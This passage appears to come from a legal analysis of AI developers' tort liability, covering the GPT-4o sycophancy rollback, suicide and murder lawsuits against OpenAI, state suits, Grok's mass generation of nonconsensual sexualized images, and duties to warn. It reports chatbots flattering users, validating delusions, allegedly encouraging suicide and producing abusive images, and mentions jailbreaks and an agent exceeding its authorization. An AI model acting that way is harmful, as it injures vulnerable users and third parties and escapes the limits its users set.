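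The contrast with April 2025 partly reflects better procedure. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioral problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A jury could see this as evidence that the company had become more careful.

The same decision would hurt OpenAI, or a competitor, if it later released a model that had failed a sycophancy test. The company would struggle to argue that delaying a launch over bad behavior was impractical when OpenAI had just delayed a more important one. The decision is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI was reckless in 2025, because its managers had test results that identified the problem in September 2026 but only testers' impressions, and no test, in April 2025.

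### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing in 2024 to launch ahead of Google, and that the model's design encouraged their son to depend on it. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that no one intervened. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to accuse OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules for conversations about suicide, which would be intentional misconduct rather than recklessness.

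OpenAI disputes this account. In its November 2025 answer, it said that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. It also blamed his misuse of the product, which is an argument about causation rather than about what OpenAI knew. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI had taken precautions. But if the chatbot also encouraged him, a jury might see them as proof that the chatbot had detected the danger and continued anyway.

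Other families sued in November 2025. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued on February 3, grouped *Raine* and 11 other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raine family and the bank handling the estate of the woman killed in Connecticut opposed it. In the petition, lawyers for the other families list the alleged defects, including heightened sycophancy, a persistent memory of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy and constant efforts to prolong the conversation.

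The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* notes that five of the first eight cases involve deaths. Adam Raine died two weeks before the April update, and the other four died that summer, after the rollback. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days between those deaths, so it cannot directly explain any of them. The episode is more useful to these families as evidence of what OpenAI learned about GPT-4o and when. It is most useful for the four later deaths, because OpenAI had acknowledged the danger by then.

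Four of the families also rely on negligence per se, using a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One adds the state's manslaughter law. Relying on the suicide law is a risky way to prove negligence, because the plaintiff would have to show that somebody acted deliberately. That is harder than showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and a chatbot cannot have the required state of mind.

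National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", not a product. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on how little developers understand about why a model chooses particular words. Defendants could use this limited understanding to argue that no specific design choice caused a harmful answer. The argument is weaker for sycophancy than for most model behavior, because OpenAI has identified several changes, including a reward signal, that it believes made the model more flattering. A family suing OpenAI can propose a different reward signal or a release test without explaining the model's individual calculations.

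By December 1, 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The product question still appears undecided, and no jury has heard any of the cases.

One of the newer suits may test what OpenAI knew after the attorneys general wrote their letter. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, four months after that letter. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations, romanticized death, and failed to end the conversation or call for help when Mathias mentioned suicide. According to KQED, his father counted 32 appearances of the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions.

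Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly subjecting real people to the risk" of harm. Knowing about a risk is an element of recklessness, and proving it would not prove that OpenAI knew Mathias would die. But his family can rely on all the warnings, research and internal data that OpenAI had by April 2026, most of which did not exist when Adam Raine died. The family would still have to show that the model Mathias used had the defects described in those warnings.

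### *Lyons v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. The bank handling Adams's estate sued in California state court. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco in December 2025. She alleges that over hundreds of hours ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions that people were spying on him and that his mother was trying to kill him. She also alleges that OpenAI rushed or ignored its safety procedures before launching GPT-4o.

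In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. According to Daily Journal, his ruling concerned only the overlap with the state case, not whether OpenAI was at fault.

One of the judge's reasons nevertheless bears on what a plaintiff must prove. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, Seeborg wrote that a failure to warn "depends on defendants' knowledge, actual or constructive, of the risk". Constructive knowledge means what the company should have known. Seeborg added that the known risk of a user hurting himself might differ from that of a user attacking someone else.

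On that reasoning, plaintiffs cannot prove that OpenAI knew about one kind of danger by showing that it knew about another. OpenAI's estimates of how many users discuss suicide would be directly relevant to Soelberg's death, but less so to his mother's. Her estate would benefit more from evidence, such as complaints from users' relatives, that the company knew its model validated paranoid beliefs about other people.

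### The states' cases

State officials are pursuing similar allegations under consumer-protection laws. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits in their own courts. Florida and at least four of those states (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia) had signed the December 2025 letter.

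Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children. The states describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to manipulate users and keep them engaged. They also allege that OpenAI kept releasing models without enough testing after whistleblowers had made the dangers clear to it. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

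OpenAI's own account gives some support to the accusation about engagement, since it lists usage patterns among the measurements the company considers before a launch. But software companies generally study how people use their products. To show that OpenAI wanted to manipulate users, the states would need evidence that managers knew flattery increased use and chose it for that reason. OpenAI withdrew a popular update within days, which is evidence against that theory, but the states could investigate its decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025.

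Texas, which had not signed the letter, sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026), the state is suing under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law protecting children online. It alleges that ChatGPT promotes self-harm, that OpenAI misrepresents the chatbot's safety, and that the chatbot pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) reports that Texas seeks $10,000 per violation.

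Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas also asks the court to block minors from using ChatGPT and to require a court-appointed evaluator to approve new models. She notes that Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. These ties are a reason to read Paxton's press releases skeptically, but they don't affect whether the allegations are true. OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit.

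OpenAI has responded more fully on the facts in a private case over the Florida State University shooting. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is less useful against a state's deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told the public, not whether it could have predicted one user's crime.

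No court appears to have ruled on the merits of the states' suits by early December 2026. If the suits proceed, OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update may become as important as the update. In May 2025 the company publicly committed to blocking launches over behavioral problems, including on the basis of testers' impressions. If a state found that managers had later ignored testers' warnings while advertising ChatGPT as safe, it could use the broken promise as evidence of deception without proving that ChatGPT's flattery had caused a death.

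## Releasing first and moderating afterward

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update only after the public had used it for several days. Most developers rely partly on fixing problems after release, and they sometimes call this moderation, the word websites use for removing harmful posts. But a developer that patches its own model after users report a failure is in a different legal position from a website that takes down a stranger's post after a complaint. A company that identifies a dangerous user and leaves the account open is in a third position, because its knowledge is about a particular person.

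### Why a host may wait for a complaint

Removing content on notice comes from an old rule about bookstores. A bookseller cannot read every book in stock, so courts generally held booksellers liable for a defamatory book only if they knew or had reason to know what was in it. In 1991 a federal judge in New York applied that rule to the online service CompuServe. Four years later a state judge held its competitor Prodigy responsible for users' posts partly because it screened them, which gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects American hosts from most claims over users' posts. For copyright, a 1998 law lets a host avoid damages if it doesn't know about an infringing file and promptly removes it after a proper notice. The EU adopted a similar rule in 2000 for all kinds of illegal content.

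A host does not write its users' posts, often cannot tell in advance whether a post is illegal, and learns the important facts from complaints. If it were liable for everything its users wrote, it would probably delete a lot of lawful speech to be safe.

Most of this reasoning fails when the company's own model makes the content. The developer can test the model with dangerous requests before launch. One change to the model can prevent a whole class of images, whereas a host that relies on complaints removes posts one at a time. A refusal also doesn't delete anything people have already written, although it may frustrate a user who wanted something lawful.

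The developer can still point out that a user asked for the content. In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued one of its users, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexual images of children. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that xAI was then facing suits that blamed the company instead. xAI and the people suing it could both be right, since a court can hold a user and a developer responsible for the same injury if the misuse was foreseeable.

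### How Grok came to undress strangers

Elon Musk founded xAI, which bought the social network X in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The same corporate group therefore built the model, ran it and hosted many of the images. Most of the dates below come from the complaint in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), which gives only the city's account.

| Date | Event |
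|---|---|
| June 2025 | A *Glamour* reporter describes a sexualized image that Grok made from her photo at another user's request |
| August 4–7, 2025 | xAI launches the image tool Grok Imagine, with a "Spicy" mode, and soon makes it free; a reporter gets topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity |
| November 17, 2025 | A new version of Grok expands image editing |
| Late December 2025 | X users edit other people's photos with a button, and requests to put women in bikinis spread |
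| December 31, 2025 | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini |
| January 2, 2026 | News outlets report sexualized images of children |
| January 8–9, 2026 | X limits Grok's image tools there to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app stays open |
| January 14, 2026 | X announces that Grok will stop putting real people in revealing clothing there, even for subscribers |
| March 24, 2026 | Baltimore sues |
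| November 23, 2026 | Oregon and Virginia sue |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, produced the largest estimate of the damage. It used software to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the about 4.6 million that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8, then scaled up the result. It estimated that three million were sexualized, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The estimate for children depends on only about 100 sampled images, so chance alone could have made it roughly 20% too high or too low.

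*The New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of the roughly 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualized images of women. Bloomberg reported an analysis that found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. That rate would produce about 1.4 million in nine days, so the two estimates are roughly similar in scale.

None of these figures is a count of crimes. The campaign group's definition of "sexualized" included people in swimwear, and a finished image does not show whether the person in it consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it relies on software labels that do not establish whether an image was illegal. The exact number hardly matters for judging how careful xAI was, because if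 one image in 200 appeared to sexualize a child, an employee who looked at 1,000 random images would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one.

Baltimore blames Musk's post for the surge, because Grok made about 300,000 images in the nine days before it and almost 600,000 a day afterward. His post may well have encouraged people, but the editing button was new and the trend was already spreading, so the timing cannot show how much he contributed.

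### Before the reports, after them and after the restrictions

Before June 2025, the available evidence supports negligence at most. Apps that "nudify" photos had existed for years, so the danger was foreseeable, and Baltimore alleges that other developers had built safeguards against it. The case is stronger for the August launch, because a reporter found the problem within a day and xAI's own testers could presumably have found it too. *The Washington Post* reported that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which Vergnolle contrasts with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

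By late December, xAI had received months of bad publicity about the image tools, yet X let strangers edit photos directly from other people's posts. A jury could find that reckless if the plaintiffs proved that the people who approved the editing button had read the reports or otherwise knew of the danger.

To prove knowledge in January, Baltimore relies on a post from Grok's own account about "lapses in safeguards", which is weak evidence because Grok writes the replies on that account. The quoted text even ends with a count of its characters, which suggests that a chatbot wrote it. Correspondence between X and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is better evidence. Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and demanded an explanation by January 9, and X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. People at the company must have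 known about the problem by then. Leaving the tool open to everyone in the meantime looks reckless, since X showed on January 8 that it could quickly switch off image editing for most users.

Musk's own posts may matter for punitive damages in states that, like California, require malice by a senior person. He commented "Perfect" on the bikini picture of himself, which shows that he knew about the trend but not that he knew about images of children. On January 14 he wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok was supposed to allow nudity only for imaginary adults. Internal messages would help a jury decide whether to believe him.

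Baltimore describes the paywall as a way to profit from the scandal. X could reply that subscribers are easier to identify and punish. In a January letter, state attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's limited measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images, but wrote that the ability to make them seemed to be "a feature, not a bug", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. They asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making the images, remove existing ones, punish the users responsible, and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice.

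The paywall did not apply to the separate Grok app, and on January 15 two news organizations reported that people could still use the app to generate undressed images of others. Leaving that gap open is still best described as reckless, because xAI had recognized the danger and already had a restriction it could extend to the app. The January 14 restrictions on X were a serious precaution, so if users later got around them with elaborate prompts, xAI may have been only negligent, or not at fault.

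Leaving finished images online is harder to defend. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's website. If a victim had reported one of those images and an employee had decided to leave it up, the company would have known that the image was still harming a particular person.

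### What the courts and regulators have decided

Baltimore, Oregon and Virginia are suing under consumer-protection laws, so their cases depend heavily on what the companies told the public. X promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation in its rules, and xAI's policy banned pornographic depictions of real people. Baltimore also quotes a promise that Spicy mode could not use photos of real people, but this is less useful because it comes from a website other than xAI's own, and the city would have to prove that xAI was responsible for it.

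Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia can obtain up to $2,500 for each willful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement or omission separately.

Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). If true, this accusation would fit recklessness better than intent in a tort case, because a company can know that it left out a safeguard without being practically certain that anyone will be hurt. SpaceX responds that users deliberately evaded its safeguards and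 that it "acted promptly" to tighten them (Silverman, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, 2026). Whether two weeks was prompt depends partly on how many images the company knew Grok was making.

A proposed class action in California makes the more serious allegation, still unproven, that xAI knowingly lets Grok make abusive images and then trains the model on them (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If staff knew that abuse images were in the training data, the company's failure to moderate would also have been a knowing choice about data.

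Regulators in Britain and the EU have not yet reached a final decision on Grok. Ofcom opened its case on January 12, and the case was still open on October 14, when Ofcom last revised *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties to* (2026). That day Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before it can find a violation.

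Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that British law treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network like any other user's post. This covers X as the host of the image but does little to regulate the model that generated it. Some chatbots that talk only to their own user fall outside the law entirely, and Ofcom has warned that this limits what it can do about deepfakes from standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

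The European Commission's investigation was also pending on December 3, when Vergnolle criticized X for never mentioning Grok in three annual reports on the risks of its service. X had also rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. That seems right, since Grok posted its images directly into X's public feed. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week, and unlike a removal rule, it applies to the tool that makes the image.

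### The 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, a covered platform must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and victims cannot sue under it.

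The act would have done little to stop what happened in January. It doesn't require a developer to prevent its model from making the images. A victim has to find an image before asking for its removal, and may need to make a new request for an altered copy. The *Times* estimated that Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so it could have posted another 400,000 before the first 48-hour deadline expired. The act also generally covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct, which would exclude many of the bikini pictures. It applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, which include X but perhaps not a standalone chatbot app.

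A valid removal request is still useful evidence in other cases, because the platform can no longer deny knowing about that image. But removing the image promptly would not prove that the developer took reasonable care in building the model.

### A stalking victim's complaint to OpenAI

In a lawsuit over a dangerous user, the developer's knowledge of that person can matter more than its general knowledge of the model. A San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint her lawyers filed on April 9, gives an unusually detailed account of what OpenAI allegedly knew:

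- On August 28, 2025, OpenAI closed the man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI refused the same day after "carefully reviewing" the account.
- The next day, OpenAI apologized and restored the account. Doe alleges that a human reviewer made this decision.
- Soon afterward he sent OpenAI frantic emails, one with a link to a report that scored Doe by name.
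- On November 13, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him. A support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She alleges that she heard nothing more and that he kept his access.
- He then threatened her, at one point using ChatGPT to encode a message suggesting that she might be dead. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges of making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

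Doe had not seen his conversations when she sued, and relied largely on emails and reports he had sent her. Her lawyers are also inconsistent about an important fact. They first write that when the reviewer restored the account in August, it already contained a conversation called "Violence list expansion", but they later use the same title, from a September screenshot, as evidence that he got worse after the review.

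On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Doe's November email, unless OpenAI was referring to the man's impending release from custody. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

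### An automated flag and a person who knows

An automated flag means that software found something that resembles a danger, and most flags may be wrong. Suppose one in every 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users is planning violence. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flags would be correct, so a flag alone would not establish that a user was dangerous, though it would give the company a good reason to have someone look.

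The August flag in Doe's case may have been a false alarm. The man was writing obsessively about suffocation and breathing, which software could have misclassified as an interest in chemical weapons. His later arrest for bomb threats does not prove that the flag was correct. If the reviewer checked only for weapons and found none, restoring the account might have been careless or even reasonable, depending on what else the reviewer saw.

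Doe's November email is much stronger evidence because it named the victim and the user, described what he was doing with ChatGPT, and came from someone with direct experience of it. A support worker who read it knew about an alleged continuing harm to one person. If Doe's account is accurate, OpenAI's failure to check an account it had already closed once could be reckless. If an employee did check, confirmed the stalking and left the account open, that would come close to knowledge in the strict tort sense. For punitive damages in California, Doe would also have to connect the decision to someone who set company policy, not just a support worker.

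### Negligent entrustment

Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone who is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. The plaintiff must show that the lender knew or had reason to know that this particular person was unfit to use it. The claim suits Doe because it concerns OpenAI's decision to restore one man's access, and doesn't require her to prove that ChatGPT was defective for everyone else.

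The traditional entrustment rule covers physical objects, so OpenAI can argue that an account is a service and not a thing it lent. The rule also addresses physical harm, whereas Doe's main injuries are fear, distress and damage to her reputation. In Doe's favor, OpenAI could have cut off access to the account in seconds, while a car owner who has lent out the keys cannot easily get the car back. Even if a court rejected the entrustment claim, Doe could make much the same argument in an ordinary negligence claim against OpenAI for restoring the account.

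### Whether a developer must warn the victim

The leading case on warning a potential victim is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and nobody warned her before he did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognizes, or should recognize, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

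Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company may know a user only by an email address, but it can have a fuller record of the user's plans than any therapist's notes. On the figures above, a duty to warn whenever software flagged someone would send the police after 100,000 harmless people. Courts should therefore require a warning only if someone at the company reviewed the conversation and found a credible threat, or clearly should have.

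The worst case in which employees had already reviewed a user's conversations is the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence in June 2025. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't call the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The company later found that the shooter had opened a second account. Victims' families have sued in British Columbia and California.

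| Case | Automated flag before the violence | Human review | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doe* | Yes | Yes, by Doe's account, followed by her own complaint | Restored the account |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes | Yes, and staff disagreed about calling the police | Closed the account, but did not call the police |
| Florida State University | None publicly known | None publicly known | None before the shooting |

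Negligent entrustment is a weaker claim for the Tumbler Ridge families than for Doe, because OpenAI took the account away. The families could argue that OpenAI should have blocked the second account, but their main complaint is that nobody called the police. The employees' debate proves that people at OpenAI recognized a possible danger. It might also show that managers considered the evidence and made an honest mistake, which would be negligent at most. Recklessness would require evidence that the managers believed the threat was serious and stayed silent anyway. The families must also prove that the police could have prevented an attack eight months later.

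OpenAI moved in September 2026 to dismiss Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360. The argument about knowledge is plausible if no employee had seen his conversations, but Joshi can argue that a careful company would have detected him. She can also challenge the advice ChatGPT allegedly gave him, a claim that does not depend on a duty to warn. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI was at fault in *Doe* or over Tumbler Ridge.

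A newer suit alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). A conversation like that identifies the victim, so a warning is practical, but only if someone reads the conversation in time.

### Fixing a model after release

When a seller discovers a danger after the sale, section 10 of the Restatement's volume on product liability makes the duty to warn depend on four things: whether the risk is substantial, whether the seller can identify and reach the people at risk, whether they could act on the warning, and whether the danger justifies the burden of warning them. A chatbot company can message its users, but it may have no way to reach people like those in Grok's pictures, who may never have used the product, so it has to fix the model to protect them.

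Courts have been more reluctant to require recalls. Section 11 of the same volume makes a seller liable in connection with a recall only if the seller failed to carry out one required by law, or began one voluntarily and did it carelessly. The main reason for this narrower rule is that finding and repairing thousands of old machines can be very expensive. Some states go further. California, for example, lets a jury decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired the product.

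That reason hardly applies to a model on the developer's own servers. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, without asking users to return anything. An update can cause new failures or break other companies' applications, so a developer may need time to test it. But the developer can usually switch off the dangerous feature or restore an older version in the meantime. A developer that waits weeks to act after confirming a serious danger needs a good explanation.

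A developer that has published a model's weights can warn people, release a safer version and ask websites to stop distributing the old one, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers. Courts should not blame it for failing to do so, but when they judge its decision to release the model, they can consider that any mistake would be permanent. A company that plans to publish weights therefore has reason to test longer than one that keeps control of its model, and it cannot use a plan to patch problems later as an excuse for skipping a test.

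### When learning from use is reasonable care

Developers have a good argument for releasing models before they have found every flaw. Millions of users try things that no tester would think of, so a long private test can miss problems that appear within hours of a public launch. A gradual release lets the developer find some of these problems while few people are exposed. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse.

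A gradual release works best for catching common failures. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot to 2 million people for two weeks, and a flaw in it causes one serious injury for every 20 million user-weeks. The trial covers 4 million user-weeks, so the developer should expect 0.2 injuries and will probably see none. If 200 million people then use the chatbot, the flaw will injure about ten of them every week. A trial without injuries is therefore poor evidence that a rare danger doesn't exist, and the developer still needs tests designed to provoke it.

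Grok's failure, by contrast, was so common that a limited trial would have revealed it almost immediately, and xAI could have stopped before the trend spread.

A developer that releases a model to learn from how people use it is most likely to be taking reasonable care if it has already tested for foreseeable dangers, starts with a small group of users, and has staff who read reports and can stop the release. The possible harm should also be limited enough that the developer can correct a mistake in time. The harm from an awkward writing style or a wrong restaurant recommendation is that limited, but the harm from help with a biological weapon is not.

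It also matters who bears the risk. Adults who join a trial can agree to use a flawed assistant, and may benefit from it. The women and children whose photos Grok altered had not agreed to anything, so xAI could not fairly treat their complaints as its first safety test.

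## Why a developer at fault may still not be liable

Even if a plaintiff proves that a developer was careless, or worse, the developer can argue that its fault did not cause the injury, that somebody else should pay, or that a statute, the Constitution or a contract bars the claim. Proof of recklessness or intent weakens only some of these defenses.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

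The plaintiff must show that the injury probably would not have happened but for the developer's fault. This requirement is the same whether the developer acted negligently, recklessly or knowingly. If a company recklessly skipped a safeguard that would not have prevented the injury, skipping it did not cause the injury.

OpenAI has hinted at this defense in the Florida State University case. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given the gunman information available "across public sources on the internet", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. If he would have found the same facts with a search engine, ChatGPT's answers made no difference. Vandana Joshi's complaint partly avoids this problem by also alleging that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" in conversations that would have led "any thinking human" to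 see that an attack was imminent, as News From The States quotes it. On that theory, it doesn't matter that the facts were available elsewhere, but Joshi must prove that detecting the threat would have led somebody to stop him. A survivor who sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates in August 2026, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, will probably face the same difficulty.

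California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so this is usually no easier to prove than but-for causation. The main exception is when two causes were each enough to produce the harm. If two chatbots separately gave a user encouragement that would have been enough to cause his death, neither company could escape liability by blaming the other.

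Even when a developer's conduct caused a harm, the harm may be too remote for liability, because courts limit liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that language models make this rule hard to apply because their particular mistakes are unpredictable. Yao accepts that foreseeing the general kind of failure may be enough to establish a duty of care, but thinks it does not show how to divide the blame. The limit also depends on the grade of fault. Under section 33 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person who causes harm recklessly or intentionally is liable for a broader range of consequences than one who was merely negligent.

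### Suicide, crime and jailbreaks

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the causal chain between a careless defendant and the death. They made exceptions if the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental illness that made the impulse uncontrollable. Many courts now consider whether suicide was one of the risks that made the conduct careless. That approach helps the families suing chatbot makers, who say the developer should have prevented its chatbot from encouraging suicide. Under the older rule they would need psychiatric evidence about the person's state of mind.

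Holding someone liable for a suicide is much easier with proof of intent. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the person who died did not act on an uncontrollable impulse. Few families could prove that an AI developer meant to cause such distress.

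A stranger's crime can also break the chain of causation, but not if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. OpenAI argues that it could not have known about the Florida gunman's plan, but this is a weak answer to the complaint that it built a system unable to recognize such a plan.

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. Developers pay testers to do it before launch, so they can hardly call it unforeseeable. If one sentence of role-play defeats the safeguards, the developer should have expected somebody to try it. But a user who spends forty hours on it, or retrains an open-weight model, would probably have defeated an additional safeguard too, in which case the developer's failure to add one did not cause the harm.

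### Sharing the blame with the user

Most states reduce a plaintiff's compensation by the plaintiff's own share of the fault. Since 2023, Florida has barred plaintiffs who were more than half at fault from recovering anything in most negligence cases. California has no such cutoff, so a user found 60% at fault could still recover 40% of their damages. A developer found reckless can usually still raise the plaintiff's fault as a defense, but the recklessness gives jurors a reason to assign the developer a larger share.

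An injured bystander is usually blameless, and the dispute is over how much the developer must pay if the user has no money. State rules differ widely. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a store reduce its liability by shifting blame to a gunman who had shot a customer in its parking lot. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but OpenAI is not being sued as a property owner. If the older rule applies, OpenAI might have to pay full compensation for the university shooting even if it was only negligent.

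### Blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", in the words of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislative staff had worried that a company would present its model as an independent force that broke the causal chain.

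AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable, and they may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If an agent told to make money hacks into a bank, its developer can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent with that instruction to hack anything, but not that the agent chose to do so on its own. The evidence for the two arguments would be much the same, so judges may find it hard to allow one and exclude the other. The excluded argument was already weak, because the law has never treated software as a person whose free choice could relieve its maker of liability. AB 316 may matter more to businesses that only use AI, which now cannot blame a system they bought.

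In summer 2026, a federal appeals court took a similar view of the federal hacking law, holding that the person behind an AI agent, not the agent, gains access to a computer. Techdirt points out that the harder problem is deciding who that person is.

Yao proposes that courts decide such questions from the log of the interaction. If a person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the person sets a goal and the agent plans the steps, or the AI gives advice that the person follows, courts would borrow from the law on contractors and professional advisers. If the agent acts outside what the user authorized, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee leaving work to run a personal errand. Employers are generally not liable for harm caused on such errands, so by analogy the user would not be responsible for the drift, and the developer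 could face a product claim.

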